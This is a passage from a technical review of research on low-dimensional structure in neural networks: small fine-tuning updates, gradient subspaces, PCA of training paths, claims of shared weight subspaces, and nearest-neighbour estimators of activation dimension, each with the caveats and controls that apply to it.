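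The high correlation is also less surprising than it looks. After training on answers alone, the model solved only 15% of the GSM8K test problems, so it presumably had to memorize many of the training problems to get 63% of them right. Memorizing random labels also took far more dimensions than learning to recognize digits. The measure clearly distinguishes styles that the model has to memorize from styles that it can generalize from, but it ranks the good ones much less well. Among the six styles that needed fewer than 3 million parameters, the rank correlation with accuracy is only about 0.2.

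On a group of puzzles about number sequences, rotated cubes and counting rectangles, giving the answer alone needed the smallest adapter and had the highest accuracy of the four styles tested, so more reasoning is not always easier to learn. A style seems to need few parameters when it suits both the task and what the model can already do. Consistent with this, the second-best predictor on GSM8K was the probability the pretrained model assigned to the solutions, with a correlation of 0.82.

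### What a very small update changes

There are four main explanations for how so few parameters can improve a model: it learns a new skill, it uses an existing skill more reliably, it changes the style of its answers, or it recalls problems from its pretraining data.

The smallest updates are the least likely to add a new skill. Thirteen 16-bit parameters hold 208 bits, about as much as a short sentence of text. This is far too little to store methods for solving word problems, so nearly all the necessary knowledge must already be in the pretrained weights.

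The results of Kulkarni and colleagues are consistent with the idea that fine-tuning helps a model use an existing skill more reliably. Training 256 parameters raised the sampled accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K from 64.9% to 80.5%, still below the 88.0% that the model reached before training with greedy decoding. On MATH-500, sampled accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.4%, compared with 64.0% for greedy decoding before training. The model could already produce many of the correct answers, and training made it less likely to make mistakes when sampling.

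Fine-tuning also does not seem to depend on training any particular set of weights. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to small Qwen2.5 models while training only a random 1% of the weights. Twenty different choices of the 1% all worked about equally well, although any two overlapped no more than expected by chance. This is good evidence of redundancy, since many separate sets of weights can produce the same improvement. It does not show how the model solves the problems or whether its method is simple.

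Some of the gains come from changes in the model's style. Morris and colleagues suggest that a few parameters may be enough to make a model write longer solutions, which often helps in mathematics. Kulkarni and colleagues tuned two parameters with Bayesian optimization and raised the greedy accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K by 27 points. Part of this gain came because the model stopped repeating itself endlessly, which had spoiled many of its answers.

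The format of the prompt can have a similar effect. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse on MATH-500 when the questions were put in the official chat format. Reinforcement learning in that format mostly restored the greedy accuracy the model already had without the format. Scoring programs add to the problem. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes a rule in the Qwen2.5-Math evaluation code that searches the text for a letter when the correct answer is a letter from A to E and the program has not extracted one. Without such a rule, a model could gain points just by learning to put the same answer in the expected place.

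There is also strong evidence that Qwen models saw some of the test problems during pretraining. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gave models only the first part of each problem. Two Qwen2.5 models completed about 58–60% of MATH-500 problems, but at most 3% of problems from a newer competition, AIME 2025. A Llama model completed close to 0% of both sets.

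Experiments with meaningless rewards support the same conclusion. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that rewarding answers at random noticeably improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, but did little for Llama or made it worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) rewarded incorrect answers and found that Qwen3-8B improved substantially, while Llama and another open model, OLMo, did not. A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so the improvement must come from something the model could already do. That could be recalling memorized answers, using a better format, or reasoning more consistently.

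These explanations are compatible, since a model may need only a change of format to produce an answer it remembers. Qwen's gains on familiar tests probably come mostly from using existing skills more reliably and from changes of style, and contamination makes the gain on MATH-500 a poor measure of reasoning. If training adds a new skill in any of these experiments, it more likely does so with much larger updates. A LoRA of 81 million parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B's sampled accuracy on MATH-500 to 72%, 8 points above the untrained model's greedy score. Even this gain could come partly from better formatting, or from abilities that greedy decoding does not reveal.

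## Looking for one subspace shared by training steps or by many models

Random subspace training fixes its directions before training starts. Other researchers first record the gradients, training paths or final weights of ordinary training, then look for a few directions that describe most of the data. Almost any such record can be summarized this way, so they need a further experiment to find out whether those directions account for the network's performance.

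### Gradients and steep directions

The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, describes how the loss curves at a point in weight space. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. In a network that sorts inputs into k classes, about k eigenvalues are usually much larger than the rest.

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured how much of the gradient lies in these k steep directions. They trained with SGD, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step, but used the gradient over the whole training set for the measurement. In a fully connected network on MNIST and two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the fraction of the gradient's squared length in these directions started small and rose to nearly 1 early in training. The fully connected network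 had 89,610 weights, so a random direction would have about 0.01% of its squared length in any ten given directions.

After about 100 steps, the ten steepest directions also kept spanning much the same subspace, while the next ten were soon replaced by others. Gur-Ari and colleagues argued that learning may take place mostly within the top ten. A small gradient descent step lowers the loss by about the learning rate times the gradient's squared length. If nearly all of that length lies in ten directions, a step along those ten alone should lower the loss nearly as much.

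Even if the argument were right, the result would not be evidence of simple organization, because it also appeared with random labels. To cover more cases, Gur-Ari and colleagues used an indicator that takes less computation, the alignment between the gradient and the product of the Hessian and the gradient. For fully connected networks on MNIST, it was about 0.96 with the real labels and 0.86 with random ones. They estimated that a random vector within the steep subspace would score about 0.87. The gradient therefore seems to concentrate in a few directions even when the labels follow no rule.

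### Removing the steep part of each step

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested the argument directly in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained networks with SGD until the steep component averaged more than 95% of the gradient's length. They then continued training in three ways: with ordinary SGD, with steps that kept only the steep component, and with steps that left it out. They recalculated the steep directions at every step, so the subspace could turn as the weights moved. The main tests used a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST images, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a transformer that classified the sentiment of 1,000 sentences.

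The training loss stopped falling in all three networks when the steps kept only the steep component, but it fell as well as with ordinary SGD when the steps left that component out. Essentially all of the reduction in loss therefore came from the perpendicular remainder, which is small. If the steep component has 95% of the gradient's length, the remainder has about 31% of the length and 10% of the squared length. The networks still had plenty to learn at the time of the switch, when the convolutional network's training accuracy was about 53% and the transformer's about 69%.

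Song and colleagues explain the result with a loss that has only two weights:

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²)

This is a valley with steep walls in the x direction and a floor that slopes gently down along y. To imitate SGD, they add either 100xy or −100xy to the loss at random at each step, so the added term averages to zero. Suppose the weights are at x = 0 and y = 1, and the learning rate is 0.0001. One noisy step moves x to 0.01 or −0.01. The gradient of the true loss then has size 10 along x and 1 along y, so the x component accounts for 99% of its squared length. But the displacement in x contributes only 0.05 to a loss of about 0.55, and the next noisy step is likely to displace the weights again, so lasting progress has to come from moving along y.

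This explains how the full gradient could point in the steep directions in Gur-Ari and colleagues' measurements even though it contains no sampling noise. The noise of earlier steps had already pushed the weights up the valley walls. When Song and colleagues switched from small batches to the whole training set at a small learning rate, the gradient's alignment with these directions quickly disappeared, and it returned when they switched back. With large learning rates, the alignment also appeared when training on the whole set, but the steep component again did not lower the loss.

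This may also help explain why common optimizers work well. In tests on the transformer, plain gradient descent had an effective learning rate of 0.01 in all directions. Momentum, which carries over part of each step into the next, changed this to about 0.007 in the steep directions and 0.083 in the others. Adam with momentum had effective rates of 0.0004 in the steep directions and 2.7 in the others. Training was faster when the rate outside the steep subspace was higher.

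These experiments do not contradict a d90 of 750. A random subspace includes a little of every direction, steep or flat, and removing ten steep directions still leaves almost D dimensions. The experiments show that the ten steepest directions are not enough for training, but they do not show how many others it needs.

The steep directions still affect training in other ways. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* argues that fluctuations along them help move SGD towards flatter regions. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) studies combining steps along steep and flat directions to balance speed against stability.

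Two papers use the word "bulk" for different subspaces. Song and colleagues use it for everything outside the steep subspace, and training succeeded there. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) calculates how a small change to the starting weights would alter the final weights, and uses "bulk" for the directions in which training passes such changes on almost unaltered. Training in this bulk made no progress, but it worked nearly as well as usual in about 750 directions that amplify changes, or in about 1,000 that shrink them. As with lottery subspaces, finding these directions requires training the whole network first.

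### Principal components of a training run

A training run traces a path through weight space. To summarize it, researchers save the weights at n moments, subtract their average, and apply principal component analysis. Finding that two or three directions hold most of the variance doesn't by itself show that training took place in a space of two or three dimensions.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of High Dimensional Random Walks with Comparison to Neural Network Training*, calculated what the same analysis gives for a path with no structure at all. Each step of their walk goes in a fresh random direction. In a space of many dimensions these steps are nearly perpendicular, so a walk of 1,000 steps moves about equally far in each of 1,000 dimensions. Yet for a long walk, the share of the variance in the kth principal component is

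6 / (π²k²)

This gives 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The first five together hold 89%.

This happens because each position is the sum of all the steps so far. Points close together in time share most of their steps and so lie near each other, while the beginning and end of the walk lie far apart. The first component mostly separates early points from late ones, and the second separates the middle from the two ends. Plotting the components against each other gives smooth arcs that look like directed movement, even though every step was random.

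Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analyzed a linear model trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The variance was spread over the components much as it is in a random walk with a steady drift in one direction. A training run with 90% of its variance in five components is therefore close to what a structureless walk would give. To show that a path is unusually low-dimensional, a researcher has to compare it with random walks with the same number of steps and the same drift.

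Principal components may also pick out directions that matter little to the network. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya et al., 2026) shows that near a minimum, under simplifying assumptions, the variance of the weights levels off in steep directions but keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps in nearly flat ones. The paper's experiments on image and language models showed the same difference. After a long enough run, some of the largest components could therefore be directions in which the weights drift because the loss hardly constrains them.

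Methods that allow for curved paths also have problems. *Deep learning, stochastic gradient descent and diffusion maps* (2022) estimated the dimension of the path from links between each point and its near neighbours. The estimates included 27 dimensions for one choice of starting weights and 178 when all the weights started at zero. The technique needs a distance scale that determines which points count as near. With a fixed scale, the estimated dimension kept falling during training, but only because the steps got shorter and the scale became too large for them. When the scale was adjusted to the steps, the estimate stayed about the same after the first few steps.

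### Comparing networks by their predictions

Comparing weights across networks is harder, because different architectures have different weight spaces, and even two networks that compute the same function can have their hidden units in a different order. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by comparing predictions. They represent each network by the probabilities it assigns to every class for every image, measure how much these probabilities differ between networks, and draw a map whose distances match those differences as closely as possible.

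The map covers about 150,000 models with various architectures, sizes, optimizers and starting weights. Three dimensions explain 76% of the "stress", which measures how well the map preserves the distances between models. The 76% is not a share of the variance of the weights, and networks close together on the map can have completely different weights.

Some of the similarity is unavoidable because most of the networks begin with nearly uninformative predictions and move towards the same correct labels. Many of the models are also snapshots from the same training runs, so far fewer than 150,000 are independent. Mao and colleagues partly addressed the first problem by starting some networks from very different predictions. These networks still approached the solution along a similar manifold.

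Another control could use artificial paths with the same start and end, along which the images become correctly classified in a random order. If those paths needed many more dimensions, that would suggest that real networks learn the images in a similar order, but it would not show that their weights share a subspace.

### One subspace for hundreds of models

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* that the weights of networks with the same architecture tend to converge to a shared low-dimensional subspace, largely regardless of their starting values, the training data and the task. The collections they analyzed include 500 LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral-7B, about 500 vision transformers, 177 GPT-2 models and 50 Llama models.

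They analyze one layer at a time. In the simplest version, they gather the rows of that layer's weight matrix from all the models, subtract the average row, and find the principal components of the pooled rows. They keep the leading components, often 16, and rebuild each model from these.

In a "16-dimensional subspace" of this kind, each row of a matrix has its own 16 coefficients, so specifying a model takes far more than 16 numbers. A matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns shrinks from 589,824 numbers to 12,288, plus the shared directions. Another version also compresses the columns. With 16 directions on each side, it leaves 256 coefficients for the matrix, and a model has many such matrices.

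Rebuilding the vision transformers lowered average accuracy only from 94.4% to 94.1% for the models used to determine the subspace. For about five models not used, it fell from 91.3% to 87.8%, which raised the error rate by 40%. Storing the whole collection this way takes about a hundredth of the space, which is useful whatever explains the results.

### The shared ancestor

The models may share a subspace simply because they are related. Kaushik and colleagues describe the vision transformers as having various initializations, but the paper lists them under a heading for fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model, and many of their names include that model's name. The Llama models are fine-tuned versions of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, and the adapters all modify the same Mistral model. The list of GPT-2 models includes a long series from one uploader, with names taken from software projects.

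Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so hundreds of models fine-tuned from one ancestor are nearly copies of each other. Readers raised this objection online, and one reply was that the models had learned from very different data. That is true, but they still started from the same weights. Kaushik and colleagues compare their results with what they would expect if the models had learned independent directions. Models with a common ancestor would have more in common than this baseline predicts even if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

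Subtracting the average does not solve the problem. When the method compresses only the rows, it subtracts a single average row, and most of the ancestor's matrix stays in the data. When it compresses both rows and columns, it subtracts the average of the complete matrices, which should be close to the ancestor, but adds this average back when it rebuilds a model. The rebuilt model may then work mainly because the ancestor does, with the 16 directions supplying only a small correction.

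A better baseline would use no shared directions, only the average weights, or the ancestor's, combined with each model's own first and last layers, which the analysis excludes because they differ between tasks. The published comparison for the vision transformers gives accuracies only for the original and rebuilt models. If the baseline scored 85% on the held-out models, the 16 directions would account for less than 3 points of the 87.8%.

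The Mistral adapters are a better test because they contain only the changes from the ancestor. Kaushik and colleagues extracted directions from different numbers of adapters and used them to rebuild adapters for nine other tasks. The score measures how closely the model's answers match reference answers:

| Adapters used to find the directions | Score on nine other tasks |
|---|---|
| 50 | 55.8 |
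| 150 | 66.1 |
| 250 | 71.9 |
| 450 | 72.3 |
| Original adapters, not rebuilt | 73.7 |

With directions from 450 adapters, the rebuilt adapters scored nearly as well as the originals, which is good evidence that fine-tuning updates to one model have a lot in common. But the subspace depends heavily on the collection of adapters used to find it. Fifty adapters of rank 16 supply 800 vectors for each matrix, more than enough to determine 16 directions if every task used the same ones. The large improvement between 50 and 250 adapters suggests that new tasks keep adding directions that earlier tasks used little.

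Kaushik and colleagues also rebuilt adapters from the leftover directions, and performance was much worse. This confirms that the leading directions matter more, but it is weak evidence of universality, because the leftover directions hold less of the variance in any collection of adapters.

### Networks trained from scratch

Networks with no common ancestor are the most important test of the hypothesis. Kaushik and colleagues used nine ResNet-50 networks, which other researchers had trained from random weights on datasets of objects, scenes, faces, medical scans and digits. For each of five networks, they found shared directions from the other eight and rebuilt the network from those. They kept enough directions to explain a chosen share of the variance:

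| Variance kept | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 60% | 56.7% |
| 70% | 70.0% |
| 80% | 77.9% |
| 90% | 80.4% |
| 95% | 80.9% |
| Original networks | 81.0% |

This result is much harder to dismiss because the networks share no ancestor and the tests use networks left out of the calculation. However, the shared subspace lies within a space of at most nine dimensions. The analysis treats each kernel, a small grid of weights in a convolutional layer, as a separate point, and the largest kernels in these layers are 3 by 3.

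In a related experiment, Kaushik and colleagues trained only the coefficients of the shared directions. They trained 1.28 million coefficients when the directions explained 60% of the variance and 2.10 million when the directions explained 80%. A ResNet-50 has about 1.26 million 3 by 3 kernels, so this is about one or two coefficients per kernel. About half of the network's convolutional weights are in 1 by 1 kernels, which are single numbers and cannot be compressed this way.

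The result therefore shows that kernels from different networks contain similar spatial patterns, which is a much weaker finding than a subspace shared by whole networks. The coefficients still determine how strongly each channel of one layer affects each channel of the next, and there are over a million of them. The kernels may be similar because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, which would make smooth kernels useful for almost any visual task. Replacing the shared directions with a few standard smooth patterns not taken from any network would test this explanation. If accuracy were just as high as with the shared directions, the similarity would mainly reflect the smoothness of images.

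Treating kernels as separate points also avoids the problem of unit order, because swapping hidden units rearranges the kernels but leaves each one intact. For the large matrices in a transformer, swapping units in one layer rearranges the coordinates of every row in the next, so two networks that compute the same function may appear to use different subspaces. Fine-tuned models mostly keep the unit order of the model they started from, but researchers would have to match up the units of transformers trained from scratch before testing the hypothesis on them.

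### Explained variance and preserved function

The ResNet table also shows that the share of variance kept is a poor substitute for testing performance. Keeping 90% of the variance lowered accuracy by less than one point, but keeping 60% lowered it by 24 points. The relationship between variance and performance also differs between kinds of network. Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt 20 networks that each generate one three-dimensional shape, keeping 95% of the variance. The average distance between the generated points and the true shape rose from 0.051 to 0.087, or about 70%. The results varied a lot, so a few bad reconstructions may account for much of the increase.

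Variance measures how much weights differ, regardless of whether the differences affect the outputs and therefore performance. In the two-weight valley, shifting x by 0.03 from the minimum raises the loss as much as shifting y by nearly 1, but the shift in y contributes about 1,000 times as much to the variance.

Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They present their theory as motivation, not as a proof of universality, and leave experiments that isolate the effects of individual factors to future work. They also note that LoRA's two matrices can change without changing their product, which is the weight update, so the adapter analysis describes the stored matrices and may not apply to the update.

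### What to check

A claim that training steps or models share a small subspace is more convincing if it passes these checks:

- The sample contains many independent cases. Snapshots of one run, or fine-tuned versions of one model, should not count as separate discoveries of the same subspace.
- The control has the same obvious sources of similarity as the real data. For a training path, this means a random walk with matching steps and drift. For fine-tuned models, it means the ancestor alone. For networks trained from scratch, it could mean untrained networks of the same architecture, or generic patterns suited to the data.
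- The researchers test performance after restricting the weights to the subspace, on models that played no part in finding it. They also report how well the model works with no shared directions.
- They remove the proposed directions and see whether training or performance suffers. If nothing gets worse, as when Song and colleagues removed the steep part of each step, the directions were not doing the work.
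- The report gives the total number of coefficients that each model still needs, as well as the dimension of the shared subspace.

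## Estimating the dimension of a layer's activations

Measuring the intrinsic dimension of a representation takes no training. The researcher leaves the weights fixed and then:

1. chooses a set of inputs,
2. runs them through the network and records one vector of activations per input at the chosen layer,
3. computes the distance between every pair of vectors,
4. applies an estimator, usually one that needs only each point's distances to its nearest neighbours.

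In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) applied these steps to ResNet152, a convolutional network, using 90,000 ImageNet photographs. Each layer he measured produces up to 401,408 activations per image. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) did the same for 28 language models answering multiple-choice questions, with one vector per question at each layer.

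The estimated dimension of a layer's activations depends on the estimator, the number of points and the distances over which the estimator compares them. Even in simulations without noise, the usual estimators can give values that are far too low when the true dimension is high.

### Why straight directions overcount

Instead of counting principal components up to a threshold, many researchers calculate the participation ratio. If the variances along the components are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, it is

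(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

This equals n when the variance is spread equally over n directions, and it needs no threshold.

Both measures can greatly overcount the dimension of a curve. Suppose the inputs to a layer differ only in an angle θ, and its 20 units compute cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ and so on up to sin 10θ. As θ goes round the circle, the activations trace a closed curve, so their intrinsic dimension is 1. But the variance is the same in all 20 directions, so the participation ratio is 20, and reaching 80% of the variance takes 16 components. The participation ratio can also be too low. For a flat rectangle ten times as long as it is wide, the variance along the length is 100 times the variance along the width, and the participation ratio is only 1.02.

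Applying principal component analysis separately to each point and its nearest neighbours reduces the effect of curvature, since a small enough piece of a curve is nearly straight. The analyst still has to decide which directions have enough variance to count. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, tried eight rules for this on 5,000 points from a 12-dimensional curved surface in a 72-dimensional space. With 80 neighbours per point, the estimates ranged from 11.1 to 23.3. The estimate also cannot exceed the number of neighbours used.

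### Two neighbours are enough

TwoNN, the most common estimator for activations, requires no variance threshold. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) derives it from the distances r₁ and r₂ between a point and its two nearest neighbours.

Assume that the points lie on a d-dimensional surface and that their density is roughly constant out to distance r₂. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. Shrinking the radius of a ball by a factor m shrinks its volume by a factor mᵈ, so the nearest neighbour lies within r₂/m with probability 1/mᵈ. Writing μ for the ratio r₂/r₁, this means

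P(μ > m) = m⁻ᵈ

The ratio therefore follows a power law with exponent d. This formula doesn't depend on the density, so the density can vary from place to place as long as it changes little within each small neighbourhood. Multiplying all the activations by a constant doesn't change the ratio either.

Under this law, the natural logarithm of μ has an average of 1/d. With one ratio from each of N points, the estimate is

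d ≈ N / (log μ₁ + log μ₂ + … + log μ_N)

If the logarithms average 0.05, the estimated dimension is 20. The closer the ratios are to 1, the higher the estimate. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface, so a point's nearest neighbour is usually almost as far away as its second nearest.

*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) gives a shortcut that divides log 2 by the logarithm of the median ratio. The table shows how small the differences between ratios become in high dimensions, and how much an error of 0.005 in the average logarithm then changes the estimate.

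| True dimension | Average log μ | Median μ | Estimate if the average is 0.005 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.414 | 1.98 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.035 | 18.2 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.007 | 66.7 |

Violations of the constant-density assumption usually matter more than random error. If the ratios are independent, the standard error is about d/√N, or 0.28 for a 20-dimensional cloud of 5,000 points.

A few very large ratios can also distort the result, so Facco and colleagues instead estimate d by fitting a line. If F is the fraction of ratios no larger than a given μ, the power law implies that −log(1 − F) plotted against log μ is a straight line through the origin with slope d. They fit this line after leaving out the largest 10% of the ratios. In a test with 2,500 points in 20 dimensions, some of them very far from the rest, the estimate was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest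 10%.

This trimming works because the remaining points stay in the same positions on the line. Deleting the same ratios from the average, without a correction, would raise the estimate by about a third. Software may offer several versions of TwoNN. In the R package *intRinsic* (2021), for instance, the user can choose between maximum likelihood, fitting a line and a Bayesian method, and can set how many extreme ratios to exclude.

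### Using more neighbours

TwoNN is closely related to an older estimator that Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel published in 2004, usually called MLE, for maximum likelihood estimator. It uses the distances r₁ to r_k from a point to its k nearest neighbours and gives each point its own estimate:

d(point) = (k − 1) / [log(r_k/r₁) + log(r_k/r₂) + … + log(r_k/r_(k−1))]

With k = 2, this is 1/log μ. The individual estimates vary a lot, so the averaging method matters. Suppose two points have log ratios of 0.01 and 0.09. Their estimates are 100 and about 11, which average about 56. Averaging the log ratios first gives 0.05, and so an estimate of 20. This method takes the harmonic mean of the separate estimates, and for k = 2 it gives exactly the TwoNN formula. In tests by Binnie and colleagues on two 6-dimensional surfaces, the harmonic mean greatly improved MLE when k was small.

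A larger k reduces random variation, but it also requires the density to stay constant over a larger region. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) introduced Gride, which lets the analyst choose the size of this region. Gride usually compares the distance to a point's 2k-th neighbour with the distance to its k-th. A ball that holds twice as many neighbours has about twice the volume, so for large k this ratio is close to 2 to the power 1/d. Gride estimates d by finding the value that best fits all the ratios. With k = 1, it is the same as TwoNN.

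The three estimators therefore rest on the same assumption. Joshi and colleagues applied all three to their language models. Comparing the estimates can reveal effects of scale or of a few outliers, but agreement between them is weak evidence that the value is right, because a failure of the shared assumption can affect them all.

### Noise and scale

The dimension of a cloud of points can depend on scale, just as a sheet of paper looks two-dimensional from a distance but is three-dimensional at scales smaller than its thickness. For nearest-neighbour estimators, the scale is the typical distance to the neighbours used, so it depends on both the number of neighbours, k, and the number of points.

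Facco and colleagues showed this with 50,000 points on a plane and a little random noise in 20 other directions. When they used random subsamples of about 1,000 points, the distances between neighbours were larger than the noise, and the estimate was 2. With more points, the neighbours were closer together and the estimate rose. With a few points it fell towards 1, since any two points lie on a line.

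Noise raises the estimate because it pushes the ratios towards 1. Random noise in many directions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. Suppose a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.1, so the squared distances are 1 and 1.21. Adding 1 to each squared distance lowers the ratio of the distances from 1.1 to about 1.05. If all the ratios changed like this, the estimate would rise from about 10 to about 20.

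Researchers look for a plateau, a range of scales over which the estimate stays about the same. They can change the scale either by applying TwoNN to smaller and smaller random subsamples or by keeping all the points and increasing k in Gride. Doimo compared the two methods on 16,000 points from a one-dimensional spiral in three dimensions, with a little noise added. At the smallest scales, both gave almost 3. At the same larger scale, Gride gave 1.006 and TwoNN about 1.3. Using all the points makes the neighbour distances less variable, so fewer of them fall within the range of the noise.

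Noise has a looser meaning for activations. A network in normal use gives the same activations every time it receives the same input, so there is usually no measurement error to remove. Small variations in the activations may come from details of the input that don't matter for the question being studied, or they may carry information that the network uses. Facco and colleagues give the example of a large molecule, whose atoms can vibrate slightly in every direction but move far in only a few. Counting all the directions or only those few can each give a correct dimension, so the analyst has to decide which scale is relevant.

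Dimension estimates on real data do not always have a clear plateau. On MNIST images of the digit 2, Facco and colleagues found a plateau at about 13.4 with subsamples of 300 to 500 images, but on images of the digit 1, Doimo's estimates ranged from 8 to 13 as the scale changed.

Choosing a plateau separately for each network or layer is also a judgement that can affect comparisons. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) varied k from 1 to 4,096 for each model, training checkpoint and layer, and chose a value from a range where the estimate was stable. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* instead averaged Gride estimates at six scales. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) chooses a separate neighbourhood size for each point, to balance robustness to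 noise against the need for constant density. If two papers use different rules, a difference of a few dimensions between their results may not reflect any difference between the networks.

### Which points belong in the cloud

Repeated inputs can spoil the calculation. If two vectors are identical, r₁ is zero and the ratio is infinite or undefined. Near-duplicates cause errors that are harder to notice. For example, 1,000 points whose log ratios average 0.05 give an estimate of 20. If ten of those points instead formed five nearly identical pairs, with each point's second neighbour about 150 times further away than its first, their log ratios would be about 5. That would roughly double the sum and cut the estimate to about 10, even though only 1% of the points had changed. Trimming the largest ratios helps, but it is better to search for duplicates first.

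Language models are especially likely to produce exact duplicates. Their first step turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a fixed vector. Before later layers add context, all prompts that end with the same token can therefore have the same vector at the last position, apart from any information about position. If every question in a dataset ends with the same instruction, there may be too few distinct points at that stage to estimate a dimension.

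The next choice is whether to analyze all the inputs together or one class at a time. The TwoNN formula assumes that all the points share a single dimension. If half the points lie on a 5-dimensional surface and half on a separate 20-dimensional one, their log ratios average 0.2 and 0.05. The overall average is 0.125, so the estimate is 8, which matches neither surface's dimension. This may well happen in practice, since *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* cites evidence that images of different classes lie on separate surfaces with different dimensions.

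Estimating each class separately avoids mixing classes but leaves fewer points, which increases the distances between neighbours. A difference between the estimates for a class and the full dataset may then come from the change of scale. A fair comparison uses the same number of points for both, or adjusts the number of neighbours, k, to match the distances. Even then, only the full-dataset estimate includes variation between classes, which a researcher may want to measure.

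With language models, the researcher also has to choose which tokens to include. Joshi and colleagues kept only the vector at the last token of each prompt, since the model uses it to predict the answer. Their cloud describes how the model's state varies from one prompt to another. A cloud made from all the tokens of a single prompt describes variation within that prompt. Its points are also less independent, because each token's vector depends on the tokens before it.

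The vectors from the tokens of one prompt can behave very differently from the last-token vectors of many prompts. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* reports that the last-token vectors of 10,000 prompts kept about the same average similarity of direction through most of the layers of Llama, Mistral and Pythia models. An earlier study had found that the tokens within a prompt became more similar in the later layers of Llama. Researchers who report "the dimension of a layer" should therefore state which tokens they used. They should also state where in the layer they recorded the vectors, since Joshi and colleagues found different patterns in the output of a layer's last component and in the running total to which the model adds that output.

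### What happens when the true dimension is known

Simulations are the best way to measure an estimator's errors, because the researcher chooses the true dimension. Doimo drew 32,000 points at random from cubes of various dimensions. For a 2-dimensional cube, comparing the distances from each point to its first and second nearest neighbours gave an estimate of 1.97. For a 50-dimensional cube, the same method gave 34, and comparing the distances to the 16th and 32nd neighbours gave 30. These last two estimates were far too low even though the data had no noise and included more points than many studies of networks use.

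Binnie and colleagues found a similar pattern with an estimator that links all the points into the shortest possible tree and measures how its length grows with the number of points:

| True dimension of the cube | Estimate with 625 points | Estimate with 5,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| 17 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| 24 | 18.0 | 18.7 |
| 70 | 40.3 | 41.6 |

The estimation error grows with the true dimension, and using eight times as many points hardly reduces it. The distance between neighbours shrinks very slowly as a high-dimensional sample grows. In 20 dimensions, halving this distance takes about a million times as many points. In low dimensions, 625 or 1,250 points were often enough for TwoNN and Gride.

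Much of the underestimation comes from the edges of the cloud. A point near an edge has neighbours on only one side, which breaks the assumption of constant density. In a 2-dimensional disc, 19% of the area is within a tenth of the radius from the edge. In a 20-dimensional ball, 88% of the volume is that close to the surface, so almost every point is near an edge. When Facco and colleagues joined the opposite faces of a 14-dimensional cube, so that it had no edges, TwoNN gave 13.9 with only 2,500 points. (Their article describes the effect of sharp edges as overestimation, but the later simulations with cubes and balls show underestimation.)

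The width of the layer matters much less. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* placed 50-dimensional balls of 5,000 points in spaces with different numbers of dimensions, and the TwoNN and MLE estimates were too low by about the same amount in each. These points had no noise, however, and Binnie and colleagues found that noise does more harm when the surrounding space has many more dimensions than the surface.

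Noise and the shape of the surface can each make an estimate too high. It is therefore not always safe to treat an estimate as a lower bound, as researchers often do because underestimation is so common. Binnie and colleagues tested MLE on 2,500 points from the rotations of four-dimensional space, which form a 6-dimensional surface in a 16-dimensional space. As they increased the number of neighbours, the estimate settled above 6, whereas on a 6-dimensional sphere it settled below 6.

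This also makes it risky to compare two high estimates. If the estimate is 30 for one layer and 34 for another, the second layer might have more dimensions, or the same number but fewer points near an edge. Comparing 3 with 30 is much safer, provided that noise and near-duplicates do not explain the gap.

### Before trusting a value

A first check is to repeat the estimate on random halves, quarters and eighths of the data, several times each, which shows both the random variation and the effect of scale. Gride can then estimate the dimension at similar scales on the full dataset. On ResNet152 the two approaches gave similar values, although TwoNN was less stable at the layer with the highest estimate. Both estimates fell as the neighbourhoods grew, especially where they were high. A plateau is good evidence that the result is not due to noise, but it does not rule out underestimation. For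 Doimo's 50-dimensional cube, the estimate fell only from 34 to 30 over a 16-fold change in k, and every value was far too low.

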